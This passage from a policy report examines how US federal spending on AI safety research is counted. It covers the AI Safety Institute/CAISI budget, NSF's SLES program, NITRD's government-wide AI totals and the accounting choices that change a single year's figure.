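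The totals cover different numbers of years. The Center for AI Policy treated the American $10 million as funding for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 combined, or $5 million a year (calculated here). It acknowledged that the United States did better than last place when the sums were divided by year, but still called the result "middling at best".

If another country had announced $50 million over five years, its total would be five times the American $10 million. Its annual budget would be $10 million, which is twice the American figure if the American money had to last two years, and equal to it if the United States could spend $10 million each year (calculated here). The March 2025 law supports the second reading, but the Center for AI Policy could not have taken it into account, because Congress passed it six months after the comparison.

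The EU figure has a similar weakness. The EU had not said how long its "initial budget" would last, so the Center for AI Policy assumed five years. If the budget was for two years, annual spending would be two and a half times the Center's estimate (calculated here).

The group warned that the comparison was not "apples to apples" because the United States invests far more in AI than any other country with an institute, so an equal safety budget would still be smaller relative to the industry. This is a fair argument about how much the country ought to spend, but it does not address the comparison's unequal periods. A reader could easily assume that the warning covers that problem too.

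The comparison is also a poor guide to funding for safety research as a whole, because it covers only the institutes. It omits SLES, all of DARPA's assurance programs, and whatever the other governments fund through universities. It is best used for the group's narrower point, that the institute's budget was small for the work expected of it. The United States expected the institute to develop the young science of AI safety evaluations, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let it test their models. According to the Center for AI Policy, the former football player Tom Brady's annual salary as a broadcaster was nearly four times the institute's budget, and the institute was working in a leaky building.

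### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Lawmakers kept asking for safety work after the new name dropped the word "safety". In July 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee told NIST, under the heading "AI Safety Testing and Evaluations", to prioritize testing AI capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm". It named cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security, and encouraged NIST to prepare to test the most capable models before release. Much of this work fits the narrow definition of safety.

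The administration's plans for 2027 are more mixed. According to Gates and Szakal, the extra $17 million would help speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure the country's "dominance" over foreign competitors. CAISI would also test commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, examine Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assess the state of AI progress.

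Some of these tasks could serve both safety and competition, such as testing whether a Chinese model can help an amateur make a pathogen. Others, such as studying how to sell American models to foreign governments, would serve only competition. The request does not divide the $17 million between such tasks, so counting all $28 million as safety funding would probably overstate the growth.

The name may change again. The House Science Committee's bill would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", keeping the abbreviation CAISI. A rival bill, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), keeps "Standards and Innovation". The House committee's vote did not change the name, so a page that already uses "Security" is probably describing the bill.

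It makes more sense to count the institute's budget by the work it funds than by the institute's name. A count limited to bodies with "safety" in their names would include up to $10 million for 2024 and nothing for 2026, though Congress set the same ceiling in both years. Counting by work is harder because someone has to check each year what CAISI does with its money, and the directions in a committee report are evidence of what senators wanted, not of what the staff did.

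### Grants to outside researchers

The institute's budget would be easier to classify if most of it went to universities as research grants. NIST did consider funding outside research, but members of Congress objected before the institute had a budget. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST that it had not published a call for AI safety research proposals or explained how it would choose recipients. They also doubted the quality of much of the field's research, which they considered self-referential and too little exposed to criticism from other experts.

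The complaint about procedure was reasonable, because an open competition lets researchers outside a small circle apply and leaves a public record for anyone counting the money. NSF had by then chosen the first SLES grantees through ordinary peer review, which suggests that a competitive program was at least feasible. The complaint about quality is harder to turn into a spending rule, since a young field may need funding before it can attract many outside critics.

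The institute is not known to have run a large research grant program. Its whole budget, capped at $10 million, also had to cover staff and testing, so it could not have afforded a program the size of SLES without giving up most of its other work.

NIST as a whole funds outside AI work. The Senate committee mentions a two-year cooperative research agreement with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit, to develop tools to counter the misuse of AI in ordering synthetic DNA and similar material. This work is close to safety in the narrow sense, but the committee gives no amount and presents the agreement as NIST's, separate from CAISI's budget.

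The largest documented example is a $20 million investment in two AI centers with MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Barron, Fjeld and Teo report that NIST announced it in December 2025. One center is meant to raise manufacturing productivity and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The $20 million is twice CAISI's annual ceiling, so including it in a safety total because it came from NIST would triple the apparent size of the CAISI budget (calculated here). The cybersecurity center might belong in a wide count, but there is no clear reason to include the manufacturing center.

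### Is testing research?

Congress funded CAISI for "AI research, standards, and testing" without saying how much should go to each. One argument for counting all of it is that the tests are still immature. Laboratories have long-established procedures for measuring the strength of steel, but nobody has a comparable procedure for finding out whether a language model would help with a biological attack or hide its abilities from an examiner. The people who run such a test usually have to invent part of it, and what they learn can improve the next one.

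NIST's accounts offer some support for counting the institute's budget as research. In their March presentation, Gates and Szakal put the laboratories' money on a line called "Research & Development", without separating out testing or guidance. But this label covers all the laboratories' work and was never meant to settle whether a particular evaluation is research. The line is part of an account called "Scientific and Technical Research and Services", a name that allows for both research and services.

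The case for counting none of the budget is that a government can test a product or write a guideline without adding to scientific knowledge. If CAISI puts a standard set of questions about dangerous chemicals to each new model, the answers may be very useful to the company and to national security officials. But after the first few models, the testing is more like a routine inspection than an experiment. Lawmakers sometimes make this distinction too. The stated purpose of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), an early draft of the June bill, is American leadership in "research, development, and evaluation" of AI, with evaluation listed separately from research.

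But excluding the whole budget would be inconsistent with how most people count university grants. They include the cost of a safety test that a professor develops with an SLES grant, so they should also include the cost when a government scientist does the same work in a NIST laboratory.

Counting only part of the budget is the most accurate approach in principle. Developing a new method for detecting whether a model deliberately underperforms would count, as would experiments to show whether the method works. Running an established test on a newly released model would not count, nor would meetings with standards bodies. However, no published figures divide CAISI's spending this way, so any percentage is currently a guess. The Senate committee asked NIST for a spending plan covering each project in its highest-priority laboratory programs, and such a plan might provide the missing figures.

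The table shows how counting the institute's budget changes an estimate for fiscal year 2024. The last column adds the $7.5 million a year in federal money for SLES. The half share is only an illustration, and the sums are this report's own calculations.

| Share of the institute's budget counted | Institute | Institute and SLES |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $7.5 million |
| Half | Up to $5 million | Up to $12.5 million |
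| All | Up to $10 million | Up to $17.5 million |

Whether to count testing matters even more for 2026. SLES had no new round that year, and AI Forge had not announced any awards. A count limited to these three programs would give up to $10 million if it included all of CAISI, and nothing if it excluded testing. Someone could therefore report either a modest rise since 2023 or a fall to zero from the same budget figures.

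The most useful solution is to list CAISI's whole budget on a separate line for testing and standards, and to say whether the total includes it. The other $45 million or more for AI at NIST belongs in an estimate of trustworthy AI research, but a narrow count should not include all of it because too little of it clearly concerns advanced AI. Neither sum should be added to the official government-wide AI total, which already has a line for NIST.

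## Government-wide AI research budgets presented as trustworthy AI spending

NIST's AI research is a small part of the official government-wide total for AI research, for which the president requested $3.1 billion in fiscal year 2024 and $3.3 billion in 2025. These are the largest figures that readers might mistake for safety spending. NITRD presented the 2024 request in a report on "trustworthy" AI, but the total has no line for safety or trustworthiness, and it covers work as varied as farm research and software that flies fighter jets.

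### How agencies report AI research

Each year, agencies sort their funding for unclassified computing and networking research into 12 categories, such as robotics, cybersecurity and large-scale data management, and report the amounts to NITRD. One category is AI, and the money in it is called core AI. Agencies also estimate how much of their funding in the other 11 categories supports AI. The sum of these estimates is called the AI crosscut.

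Suppose an agency spends $10 million on a program for managing medical data and estimates that 40 percent of the work advances AI. The whole $10 million goes in the data category, and $4 million of it also counts toward the AI crosscut. None of it is core AI, because AI is not the program's main purpose.

NITRD gives research on robots as an example of the crosscut. Its examples of core AI include general methods for machine vision and cybersecurity problems unique to AI, such as attacks that exploit flaws in a system's goals. Research on these cybersecurity problems comes close to safety in the narrow sense, but NITRD does not report how much agencies spend on it.

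The table shows the main agencies' requests. The figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) and *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), which are NITRD's yearly reports to Congress. For some rows, this report adds together the figures for several offices.

| Agency, in $ millions | Core AI, FY2025 | AI crosscut, FY2025 | Total, FY2025 | Total, FY2026 |
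|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 309.3 | 807.7 | 1,117.0 | 748.2 |
| NSF | 493.6 | 196.9 | 690.5 | 516.7 |
| Defense Department, except DARPA | 233.2 | 129.1 | 362.3 | 394.3 |
| Energy Department | 244.5 | 115.0 | 359.5 | 530.9 |
| DARPA | 313.8 | 0 | 313.8 | 241.8 |
| Agriculture Department | 102.0 | 35.5 | 137.5 | 99.3 |
| NIST | 84.8 | 10.0 | 94.8 | 54.1 |
| Others | 173.3 | 67.4 | 240.7 | 237.5 |
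| All agencies | 1,954.5 | 1,361.6 | 3,316.1 | 2,822.8 |

NIH accounts for a third of the 2025 request. Its largest entry is $422.5 million for AI work within managing and analyzing large datasets, which is more than the totals for DARPA and NIST combined. Some of that work may make medical AI more reliable, but it is only distantly related to research on controlling advanced AI.

The totals leave out classified programs. IARPA takes part in NITRD but has no row of its own in either year's budget tables, so the official total probably excludes most of IARPA's assurance research.

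### The first total left out defense

In February 2019, an executive order on American leadership in AI led NITRD to develop a standard way to count AI research. The first figure, published that September in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019), was a request of $973.5 million for fiscal year 2020. It covered only civilian agencies because, NITRD explained, the amounts for the Defense Department and DARPA "were not available".

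Estimates of the missing defense spending varied greatly. According to Federal Budget IQ (2019), Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, put the Defense Department's AI investments at nearly $1 billion. Cornillie, in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, had searched the Pentagon's research budget for five terms, including "machine learning", and found $4 billion. Adding defense would bring the 2020 total to about $2 billion using Kratsios's figure, or $5 billion using Cornillie's (both totals calculated here).

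The White House reasonably presented the civilian total as a benchmark for later nondefense budgets, but it is a poor baseline for measuring growth in all federal AI research because later totals include defense. The 2025 request is 3.4 times the 2020 request, but only 2.7 times as large without the Defense Department and DARPA (calculated here). This is easy to miss because NITRD's web page on the 2025 budget still introduces the figures as "nondefense", above a table whose total includes $676 million for defense (calculated here).

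NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* gives a civilian request of $1.5 billion for 2021, 54 percent more than the request for 2020. This is a better comparison because both figures leave out defense. The figures still don't separate out safety research, which could have grown faster or slower than the rest.

### Three totals for 2024

The official total for a single year also changes as the budget moves through its stages. The table lists the figures published for 2024 to 2026. The totals for 2024 actual, 2025 estimated and the 2026 request were calculated for this report from the council's tables.

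| Fiscal year and stage, in $ millions | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 request | 1,872.4 | 1,213.4 | 3,085.8 |
| 2024 enacted | 1,789.0 | 1,188.5 | 2,977.5 |
| 2024 actual | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| 2025 request | 1,954.5 | 1,361.6 | 3,316.1 |
| 2025 estimated | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| 2026 request | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

For 2024, the "actual" total published in May 2026 is over $900 million higher than the "enacted" total published in November 2024. Only a small part of the gap comes from supplemental funds, which the later total includes but the earlier publication listed separately. The National Science and Technology Council says actual amounts tend to exceed requests in high-priority areas because agencies receive and fund more proposals there, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the enacted amounts already reflected what Congress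 had provided.

A change in NIH's estimates also raised the AI total. NIH counted 30.5 percent of its data-management research as AI in all three years covered by the 2025 supplement, and 40.3 percent in all three years covered by the 2026 supplement (calculated here). NIH probably estimates one percentage and applies it to several years' budgets, since counting AI projects afresh each year would be unlikely to give the same share. For 2024, which appears in both supplements, the higher percentage alone added about $130 million to the AI total (calculated here). That increase, which may not reflect any new projects, is roughly 17 times the $7.5 million a year in federal money for SLES.

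NSF's entries are also hard to reconcile with the agency's own accounts. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's 2026 budget request, lists $635.65 million for AI in 2024 and $655.23 million requested for 2026, a rise of 3 percent. In the government-wide tables, NSF's AI research falls by 37 percent over the same period, from $824.9 million to $516.7 million (calculated here). Applying a safety percentage to NSF's AI budget would therefore show either growth or a steep decline, depending on the table used.

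The 2026 request is 15 percent below the 2025 request and 33 percent below the estimate for 2025 (calculated here). Only the first comparison uses figures from the same stage of the budget. Neither shows what agencies spent in 2026, because Congress rejected much of the proposed cut to science. For example, NSF received about as much in 2026 as in 2025.

No government-wide AI total for 2027 is known. The White House (2025) named AI among its research priorities for that year. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the administration requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers alone and proposed cutting nondefense research by 10 percent. A total may still appear, since the 2026 supplement came out a year after the president's budget.

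### The 2024 report on trustworthy AI

NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report*, dated July 2024, brought the $3.1 billion request for 2024 to a wider audience. Beside a chart of AI research budgets since 2018, NITRD wrote that the "unprecedented growth" reflected a "commitment to advancing safe, trustworthy, transparent, and fair AI". In the next sentence, it also mentioned leadership in AI and economic growth. NITRD did not call the whole sum safety funding, but a reader who saw only the title and the chart could easily think it was.

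Some of the growth in the chart comes from a change in what NITRD counted. The figure for 2018, the first year, covers only core AI because the AI crosscut was not available, according to a note to the chart. The crosscut made up 39 percent of the 2024 request (calculated here).

The trade press then repeated the figures. Petersen (2026), in *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence*, cites the report's full title and writes that $1.9 billion of the $3.1 billion "will be used" for core AI. Fiscal year 2024 had ended 15 months earlier, and the president's request is not a record of what agencies spent.

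The report describes agencies' work under nine strategies from the government's 2023 plan for AI research:

1. long-term investment in fundamental and responsible research
2. collaboration between people and AI
3. ethical, legal and social implications
4. safety and security
5. shared data and testing environments
6. standards and benchmarks
7. the research workforce
8. partnerships with the private sector
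9. international collaboration

Much of the work under the first strategy is ordinary applied AI. The Census Bureau compares satellite images from different dates to find new or demolished housing, and DARPA's software has flown a real F-16. The nuclear weapons agency wants AI to reduce the cost and time of designing and maintaining warheads. Weather researchers predict lightning and detect rip currents, which kill about 100 people a year in the United States. The rip-current work could well save more lives than many projects with "safety" in their titles, but it does not study how to protect people from AI.

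### What the fourth strategy includes

The chapter on safety and security is the obvious place to look for a safety total. It has 20 entries from 11 agencies (counted here), and they cover a very wide range:

- **Language models and other advanced AI.** NIST describes its AI Safety Institute and a consortium of more than 200 members. NSF lists SLES and a large cybersecurity program that includes some work on making AI systems "less prone to hallucinations".
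- **Reliability of narrower systems.** A DARPA-funded system warned pilots of objects near a runway and made no errors in eight test flights. NASA uses mathematical proofs to check software for aircraft and spacecraft.
- **Attacks and hidden behavior.** Homeland Security studies adversarial attacks on its AI systems, and NIST runs the TrojAI challenge for IARPA.
- **Misuse, privacy and policy.** DARPA built a detector for manipulated video. The Energy Department and NIH work on protecting sensitive data, and a Commerce Department agency received 1,476 public comments on AI accountability.

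Only the AI Safety Institute would clearly belong in a narrow count of AI safety research, and even then it is unclear whether its testing is research. SLES, TrojAI and the cybersecurity program might partly qualify. A count of trustworthy AI could include nearly all 20 entries, though requesting public comments is not research under any of the definitions.

The chapter gives no total for the strategy and no budgets for the programs it describes. A table near the start of the report uses an X to show which of 21 agencies put "some level of effort" into each strategy. NSF gets an X for funding university research on safety, and the Department of Veterans Affairs also gets one for considering how to include safety in its AI policies.

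Adding up the AI research budgets of all the marked agencies would not give a valid budget for safety research. The 11 agencies with an X for safety and security account for 87 percent of the 2025 request (calculated here), mostly because they include NIH and NSF. This method would count more than $800 million of NIH's AI crosscut as safety research based on two entries, one about secure computing for sensitive data and the other about an advisory committee's report.

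The yearly supplements don't divide the money by strategy either. The 2025 supplement explains changes of more than $10 million in agencies' budgets, including some of the few official amounts for work close to safety. The nuclear weapons agency requested $30 million more to start building computing systems for red teams and blue teams, which would attack and defend leading AI models to find dangers to critical infrastructure and other targets. If Congress provided it, this increase would be four times the annual federal contribution to SLES. The agency's core AI budget rose by an estimated $19.9 million in 2025 (calculated here), but the 2026 supplement does not show how much of this went to the tests.

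The total can rise even when assurance programs end, so it is a bad measure of commitment to safety. According to the 2025 supplement, DARPA's AI request fell by $32.8 million as several programs ended, including its assurance programs GARD and Assured Autonomy. The government-wide request still rose because other agencies asked for more money for other AI research.

### The same budget under other names

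NITRD's use of the word "trustworthy" changed with the administration. Its *2016–2019 Progress Report* had the subtitle "Advancing Artificial Intelligence R&D", and the supplement published in 2019 placed AI among the "industries of the future". The May 2026 supplement describes the purpose of federal AI research as helping to achieve American "global dominance in AI". NITRD kept a core AI category and a crosscut throughout.

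The 2026 supplement lists research on the interpretability, controllability and "steerability" of AI systems under the heading of security and resilience. This research is closer to the narrow sense of safety than most of the fourth strategy in 2024, so the changing descriptions do not establish that safety became a $3 billion priority in 2024 and then disappeared. It has no dollar amount either, so it is unclear whether such research grew or shrank when the language changed.

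The 2025 supplement shows how loosely the older label could be applied. Its list of work on trustworthy AI that "protects people's rights and safety" includes a Navy project that uses machine learning to help communication networks adapt. The project probably qualified because the same priority also included using AI to speed up national progress.

### Should the whole total count?

The best argument for the wide reading is that researchers often can't separate reliability from the rest of their work. An Energy Department program that develops "robust, interpretable" AI for science needs both properties to get correct results. The Defense Department funds mathematical research on why deep learning works, which could improve performance and help engineers predict failures. NIST puts validity and reliability first in its description of trustworthy AI, so a project that makes a medical model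 more accurate arguably makes it more trustworthy. Dividing such a project's budget into "safety" and "capability" would take a lot of guesswork.

Officials may also have used "trustworthy artificial intelligence research and development" in the title to mean AI research that agencies carry out responsibly, not only research about trustworthiness. The census project would then belong in the report if the bureau handles people's data with care. Doing research responsibly is a sensible aim, but it applies to all agency research, so this definition can't be used to measure how much agencies spend on any part of it.

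The argument about reliability would also make nearly all successful AI research count as safety research, because it includes every improvement in accuracy. The safety budget would then rise whenever the AI budget did. NSF rejected this reasoning when it excluded from SLES any project that makes a system safer only by improving its accuracy on standard tasks. The government's own plan has a separate strategy for safety and security, which it would not need if the other eight strategies already consisted of such work. Even under the broad definition of trustworthiness used in the hand sort of NSF grants, trustworthiness was the main aim of only 10 to 15 percent of the AI funding.

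Some projects pursue both reliability and other aims, which is a good reason to give a range for trustworthy AI spending or to count those projects in part. This overlap does not justify using the full $3.1 billion, which includes projects with no particular focus on reliability.

### What a safety line would need

NITRD already reports budgets for some narrower subjects. The 2026 supplement has a separate table for research on advanced wireless networks, for which eight agencies requested $173.6 million, part of the $572.2 million for communications. The 2025 supplement has a table, required by a 2020 law, that lists $72.3 million for the National AI Research Institutes. Congress could also require a table for AI safety.

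The federal nanotechnology program also offers a precedent for reporting spending on a technology's responsible use. It must break down its spending into five categories, including "responsible development", according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026) in *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request*. The program is about half the size of federal AI research, with $1.45 billion requested for 2026 in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget*.

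A safety line within the AI category would leave out some relevant spending, because the 2026 supplement places "assured autonomy" under networked physical systems and secure AI partly under cybersecurity. Agencies would have to estimate the safety share of each category, as they now do for AI, and show the result as part of the existing total so that nobody counts it twice. They would also need written rules with examples of what to include, and separate lines for narrow safety and for other trustworthy AI.

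The estimates would have to be more careful than NIH's fixed percentages appear to be, because narrow safety is such a small share of the total. An error of one percentage point on the 2025 request would be $33 million, more than four times the annual federal funding for SLES (calculated here). An agency that changed its method would also need to recalculate earlier years, or the change could look like new funding.

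A budget line for AI safety could also tempt agencies to relabel old work. Cornillie found that the Pentagon's AI research, as measured by keywords, grew from $1.4 billion to $4 billion in a single year. Of the 254 AI activities that continued from the year before, more than 70 had no recognizable AI component in the earlier budget. Cornillie suspected "AI-washing" but acknowledged that some of these projects might really have added AI. Officials would have the same reason to add the word "safety" if they thought Congress favored it.

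The best protection would be to publish the programs behind each agency's figure, with each program's amount and the percentage counted as safety. Outsiders could then correct a doubtful entry or apply a stricter definition without reviewing thousands of grants again. For classified work, agencies could give Congress the details privately and publish a combined amount. If the combined amount were also too sensitive to publish, NITRD would have to label the public total as a minimum.

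## How the total for one year changes with the definition and the accounting

No known published count of safety research covers NSF, DARPA, IARPA and NIST together. The official AI research budget has no line for safety and leaves out classified programs, as Federal Budget IQ points out. CSET's count of federal grants did not separate out safety, and its count of military AI research did not cover NSF or NIST. Anyone who wants a combined figure has to combine counts that different people made using different methods.

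Fiscal year 2024 is the best year for comparing totals under different definitions and accounting methods. That year, NSF budgeted for the second round of SLES and Congress first funded the AI Safety Institute. NITRD has also published the year's government-wide AI total at several stages of the budget.

### Widening the definition row by row

The table starts with the narrowest program and adds or substitutes one item at a time. All the totals are calculated here.

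| What counts | What enters, and what it replaces | Total for FY2024, $ millions | Years the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLES, federal share | Starting point | 7.5 | Average of 2023 and 2024 |
| NSF's dedicated trustworthy AI programs | $20 million for all such programs replaces the SLES figure | About 20 | An estimate from about 2023 |
| The same, plus the AI Safety Institute | Adds up to $10 million | Up to about 30 | Institute: 2024 |
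| All NSF trustworthy AI research, plus the institute | $80–120 million replaces the $20 million | 90–130 | Shares: 2018–2022. NSF's AI budget: about 2023 |
| The same, plus documented defense assurance programs | Adds up to $36.4 million for XAI and Assured Autonomy | 126–166 | Defense: 2019 |
| All unclassified federal AI research | The president's request replaces everything above | 3,086 | 2024 |

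Only the first, third and last rows are based mainly on figures for 2024 or close to it, and even those are a mix of an average, a ceiling and a request.

The $20 million in the second row probably includes some private money. The Federation of American Scientists describes the figure as NSF's spending on its dedicated programs, including SLES. If SLES accounts for $10 million of it, $2.5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, and the federal share is at most $17.5 million (calculated here). Amazon's contribution to Fairness in AI could lower that share further.

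The fourth row excludes the dedicated programs because the 10 to 15 percent share should already include them. SLES may be an exception because it opened after the sampled years. If NSF funded SLES by cutting other trustworthy AI research, the share stayed the same and the row is right. If SLES added to that research, the row should be $7.5 million higher. This difference is small compared with the $40 million width of the range, which reflects only the usual variation between years, not the full sampling error.

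The fifth row is the weakest. It uses a ceiling of $36.4 million for two DARPA programs from five years earlier, because the budget figures worked out for 2019 are the best documented ones for this kind of research. DARPA's AI request fell by a similar amount, $32.8 million, between 2024 and 2025 as several programs ended, including Assured Autonomy and GARD. This is only a rough check, because the fall reflects a different list of programs and may have been partly offset by increases elsewhere. The row omits TrojAI and BENGAL, as well as ASIMOV and Artificial Intelligence Quantified, two DARPA projects that *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) connects with measuring whether autonomous systems are ready for use. The $36.4 million is therefore, if anything, too high for the two programs it covers, and probably too low for defense assurance as a whole.

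Only the last row includes NIST's AI research outside the institute, and the safety work there cannot be separated from other work. No row includes IARPA's spending, except for any money that reached another agency's accounts, so total federal AI research could exceed $3.1 billion.

### The step that moves the total most

Counting all AI research as trustworthy AI research, the step from the fifth row to the last, adds about $2.9 billion, roughly 95 percent of the final total. This step multiplies the total by 19 to 24, while the four earlier steps together multiply it by 17 to 22 (all calculated here).

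Few people who saw what the $3.1 billion pays for would defend that step. The remaining choice that changes the total most is whether to count NSF's general grants as well as its dedicated programs. Including the general grants adds $60 million to $100 million, which triples or quadruples the total.

This choice affects the definition as well as the search method. Someone who reads every NSF grant but counts only robustness research gets $48 million from NSF (6 percent of $800 million), or $58 million including the institute (calculated here). That is about half of the total in the fourth row. The other half is mostly fairness, privacy and interpretability research. Someone worried about loss of control would count some of the interpretability research but little of the research on fairness or privacy.

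The multipliers depend on the order of the rows. Adding the $36.4 million for defense right after SLES would raise the total from $7.5 million to $43.9 million, nearly six times as much. Adding the same money in the fifth row raises the total by 28 to 40 percent (both calculated here). Because reordering the table can make defense look decisive or minor, the dollar amounts are a better basis for comparing the steps.

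A figure lower than the first row is also defensible. Only two of the 11 first-round SLES projects are clearly about generative AI. If two-elevenths of the federal money in both rounds went to such projects, a very strict count would give about $1.4 million a year (calculated here). The highest figure would then be more than 2,000 times the lowest, instead of about 410 times. Nobody has sorted the second-round projects this way, so the $1.4 million only illustrates how much the total can vary even within the narrowest program.

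### Full awards and yearly spending

Accounting choices also matter when everyone agrees on the definition. The next table counts only SLES, for fiscal year 2024.

| Way of counting SLES | $ millions |
|---|---|
| Full value of both rounds | 20.9 |
| New awards planned for the year | 10.0 |
| New awards, average federal share | 7.5 |
| Federal money for one year of work | 2.8 |

The top figure combines $10.9 million in first-round awards with the $10 million planned for the second round. Someone might produce it by searching for current SLES awards and adding up their full values. Repeating the search in 2025 and 2026 would return many of the same awards, and adding the three results could count about $21 million as more than $60 million (calculated here).

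The bottom figure is based on four assumptions: first-round teams started around the beginning of the fiscal year, second-round teams started around its end, each team spends its money evenly over three years, and NSF used half of the philanthropic money in the first round. Some projects last four years, and accounting for them would lower the figure further.

The two methods show different directions of change as well as different amounts. SLES had no new round in fiscal year 2025, so the total for planned new awards fell from $7.5 million to zero. Federal money for work under way rose from $2.8 million to about $5 million, because both groups of teams were active that year (calculated here).

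Large awards make yearly totals jump when the whole amount is counted in one year. Counted this way, Northeastern University's $9 million award for a platform to study language models would exceed the annual federal share of SLES. Spread over five years, it adds $1.8 million a year (calculated here). Spreading awards is better for comparing levels of research over time, but counting them whole better shows what an agency decided in a particular year.

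### Whose money it is

Philanthropic co-funding covers $5 million of SLES, a quarter of its two-year total, but the federal amount for 2024 depends on when NSF used that money. If NSF used all of it in the first round, taxpayers paid $5 million of the $10 million planned for 2024. If NSF saved it for the second round, taxpayers paid the full $10 million (both figures calculated here). The $7.5 million in the main table is an estimate, the midpoint of these two figures.

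Money for joint federal programs can be counted twice, because more than one agency can take credit for it. For example, NSF leads the National AI Research Institutes, a network of university centers, but other agencies help fund them. In fiscal year 2023, according to NITRD, NSF paid $64.4 million, the Agriculture Department $40 million, the Defense Department $7.2 million, NIST $4.7 million and the Education Department's research arm $2.2 million. The correct total is $118.5 million. Crediting NSF with all of it because the institutes are "NSF-led", and then adding the other agencies' contributions, gives $172.6 million, which is 46 percent too high (calculated here).

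NITRD reports that the institutes requested $110.1 million from six agencies for 2024. Most institutes apply AI to a field such as farming, so only a few matter to a safety estimate. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, which NSF funds with NIST, is the most clearly relevant. Carchidi's figures imply that an institute typically receives about $20 million for its first five years, or $4 million a year (calculated here). Counting a typical institute once under NSF and again under NIST would raise the second row's total for dedicated programs from $20 million to $24 million. A count should record each program once, with the agencies' shares listed beneath it, to avoid this duplication.

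### Requested, proposed and provided

For fiscal year 2024, the House proposed $20 million for NSF research on explaining AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills*. NSF's dedicated programs also received about $20 million, but the match is a coincidence. The final law set no specific amount for AI at NSF. Congress only encouraged the agency to keep supporting AI research and to pay attention to transparency, interpretability and explainability, according to a Rutgers guide to federal AI funding (2025).

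The total for SLES, the AI Safety Institute and any amount Congress named for explainability is $42.5 million based on the House's proposals and up to $17.5 million based on the final law (both calculated here). The House figure includes $7.5 million for SLES, $15 million for AI standards at NIST and $20 million for explainability. Part of the gap arises because the House's NIST item covered more than the institute. Most of it is the $20 million for explainability, a program that Congress never gave its own budget. NSF may still have funded explainability research from its general accounts, and the hand sort of grants was designed to find such funding.

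Authorizations can be further from what an agency receives. The 2020 law that set up the national AI initiative authorized $868 million for NSF in the first year, rising to $1.06 billion by fiscal year 2025, AIP reported. The official budget tables list a 2025 AI request of $690.5 million for NSF. A trustworthy share of 10 to 15 percent would be $106 million to $159 million of the 2025 authorization, or $69 million to $104 million of the request (calculated here).

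Even a correct figure for the agency's appropriation may not show how its AI funding changed. Erwin Gianchandani, an NSF assistant director, said that Congress had cut NSF's overall budget by about 5 to 8 percent from the previous year, according to Federal News Network's *White House science chief calls for boosting 'modest' federal AI R&D spending*. He was probably referring to fiscal year 2024. If NSF cut AI research in proportion, its $800 million would fall to between $736 million and $760 million, and the share for trustworthy AI to between $74 million and $114 million (calculated here). NSF could also have protected AI and cut other fields more deeply.

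The stage of the budget affects the government-wide total, in the last row of the main table, less in percentage terms but far more in dollars. The enacted and "actual" totals for 2024 differ by $934 million, about 125 times the federal share of SLES and several times the entire amount in the fifth row (calculated here). A change in agencies' reporting could therefore hide any plausible change in safety funding.

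### Grants that NSF later cancelled

An award can also shrink after someone has counted it. In April and May 2025, NSF terminated more than 1,000 grants that it considered out of line with its priorities, including many on diversity or misinformation. McAleese last updated his survey of safety funding in January 2025, and the hand sort of NSF grants ends in 2022, so neither estimate can reflect the terminations.

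The number of terminations does not show whether NSF ended any safety awards early. Someone would have to check each SLES award and each robustness or interpretability grant from the general programs. Fairness research was probably more exposed than the rest of trustworthy AI because its abstracts often discuss race, gender and bias, which researchers proving that a robot will stay within safe limits have little reason to mention.

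The effect of a cancellation on an estimate depends on how much of the grant the team had spent. The average first-round SLES award was about $990,000. If NSF cancelled one such award after the team had spent half of it, the university would have received about $495,000, and spending on research from that round would be 4.5 percent below the award total (calculated here). The original tally for the year would still include the full $990,000, because NSF had committed that much at the time.

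If NSF recovers the unspent $495,000 before the money lapses, it can commit the money to another grant. A list that counts the cancelled award at full value and the new grant then shows $1,485,000, though Congress provided only $990,000 (calculated here). The reduced amount is better for measuring research, while the original amount, with the award marked as cancelled, is better for measuring what NSF intended in 2024.

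Grant cancellations affect the totals for single fields more than broad totals. On the $800 million base, fairness research received about $16 million a year. If NSF cancelled a quarter of one year's fairness grants by value, each halfway through, the field would lose $2 million, which is an eighth of its funding but only about 2 percent of NSF's trustworthy AI total (all calculated here). A loss of that size could end the work of several research groups.

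### Proposals and their missing baselines

Several larger sums also circulate, but they are proposals, targets or authorizations and don't belong in a total of what the government spends. Most of the requests for more money don't include an estimate of existing funding, though one might be expected.

In 2026, RAND, a nonprofit research organization, analyzed a $10 billion national investment in trustworthy AI research. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), RAND used break-even analysis, which calculates how large the benefits would have to be to cover the cost. The analysis covers a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. For example, a $10 billion investment would break even if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion loss by one percentage point (calculated here).

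The summary gives no figure for current spending. A break-even test doesn't need one, since it compares the cost of the new research with its benefits. But how much risk an extra $10 billion would remove surely depends on what researchers have already been able to do. The sum equals about 1,300 years of federal SLES funding, 60 to 79 years of the funding in the fifth row of the main table, or a little over three years of all federal AI research funding (calculated here). Whether the proposal seems radical or modest depends heavily on which of these is the baseline.

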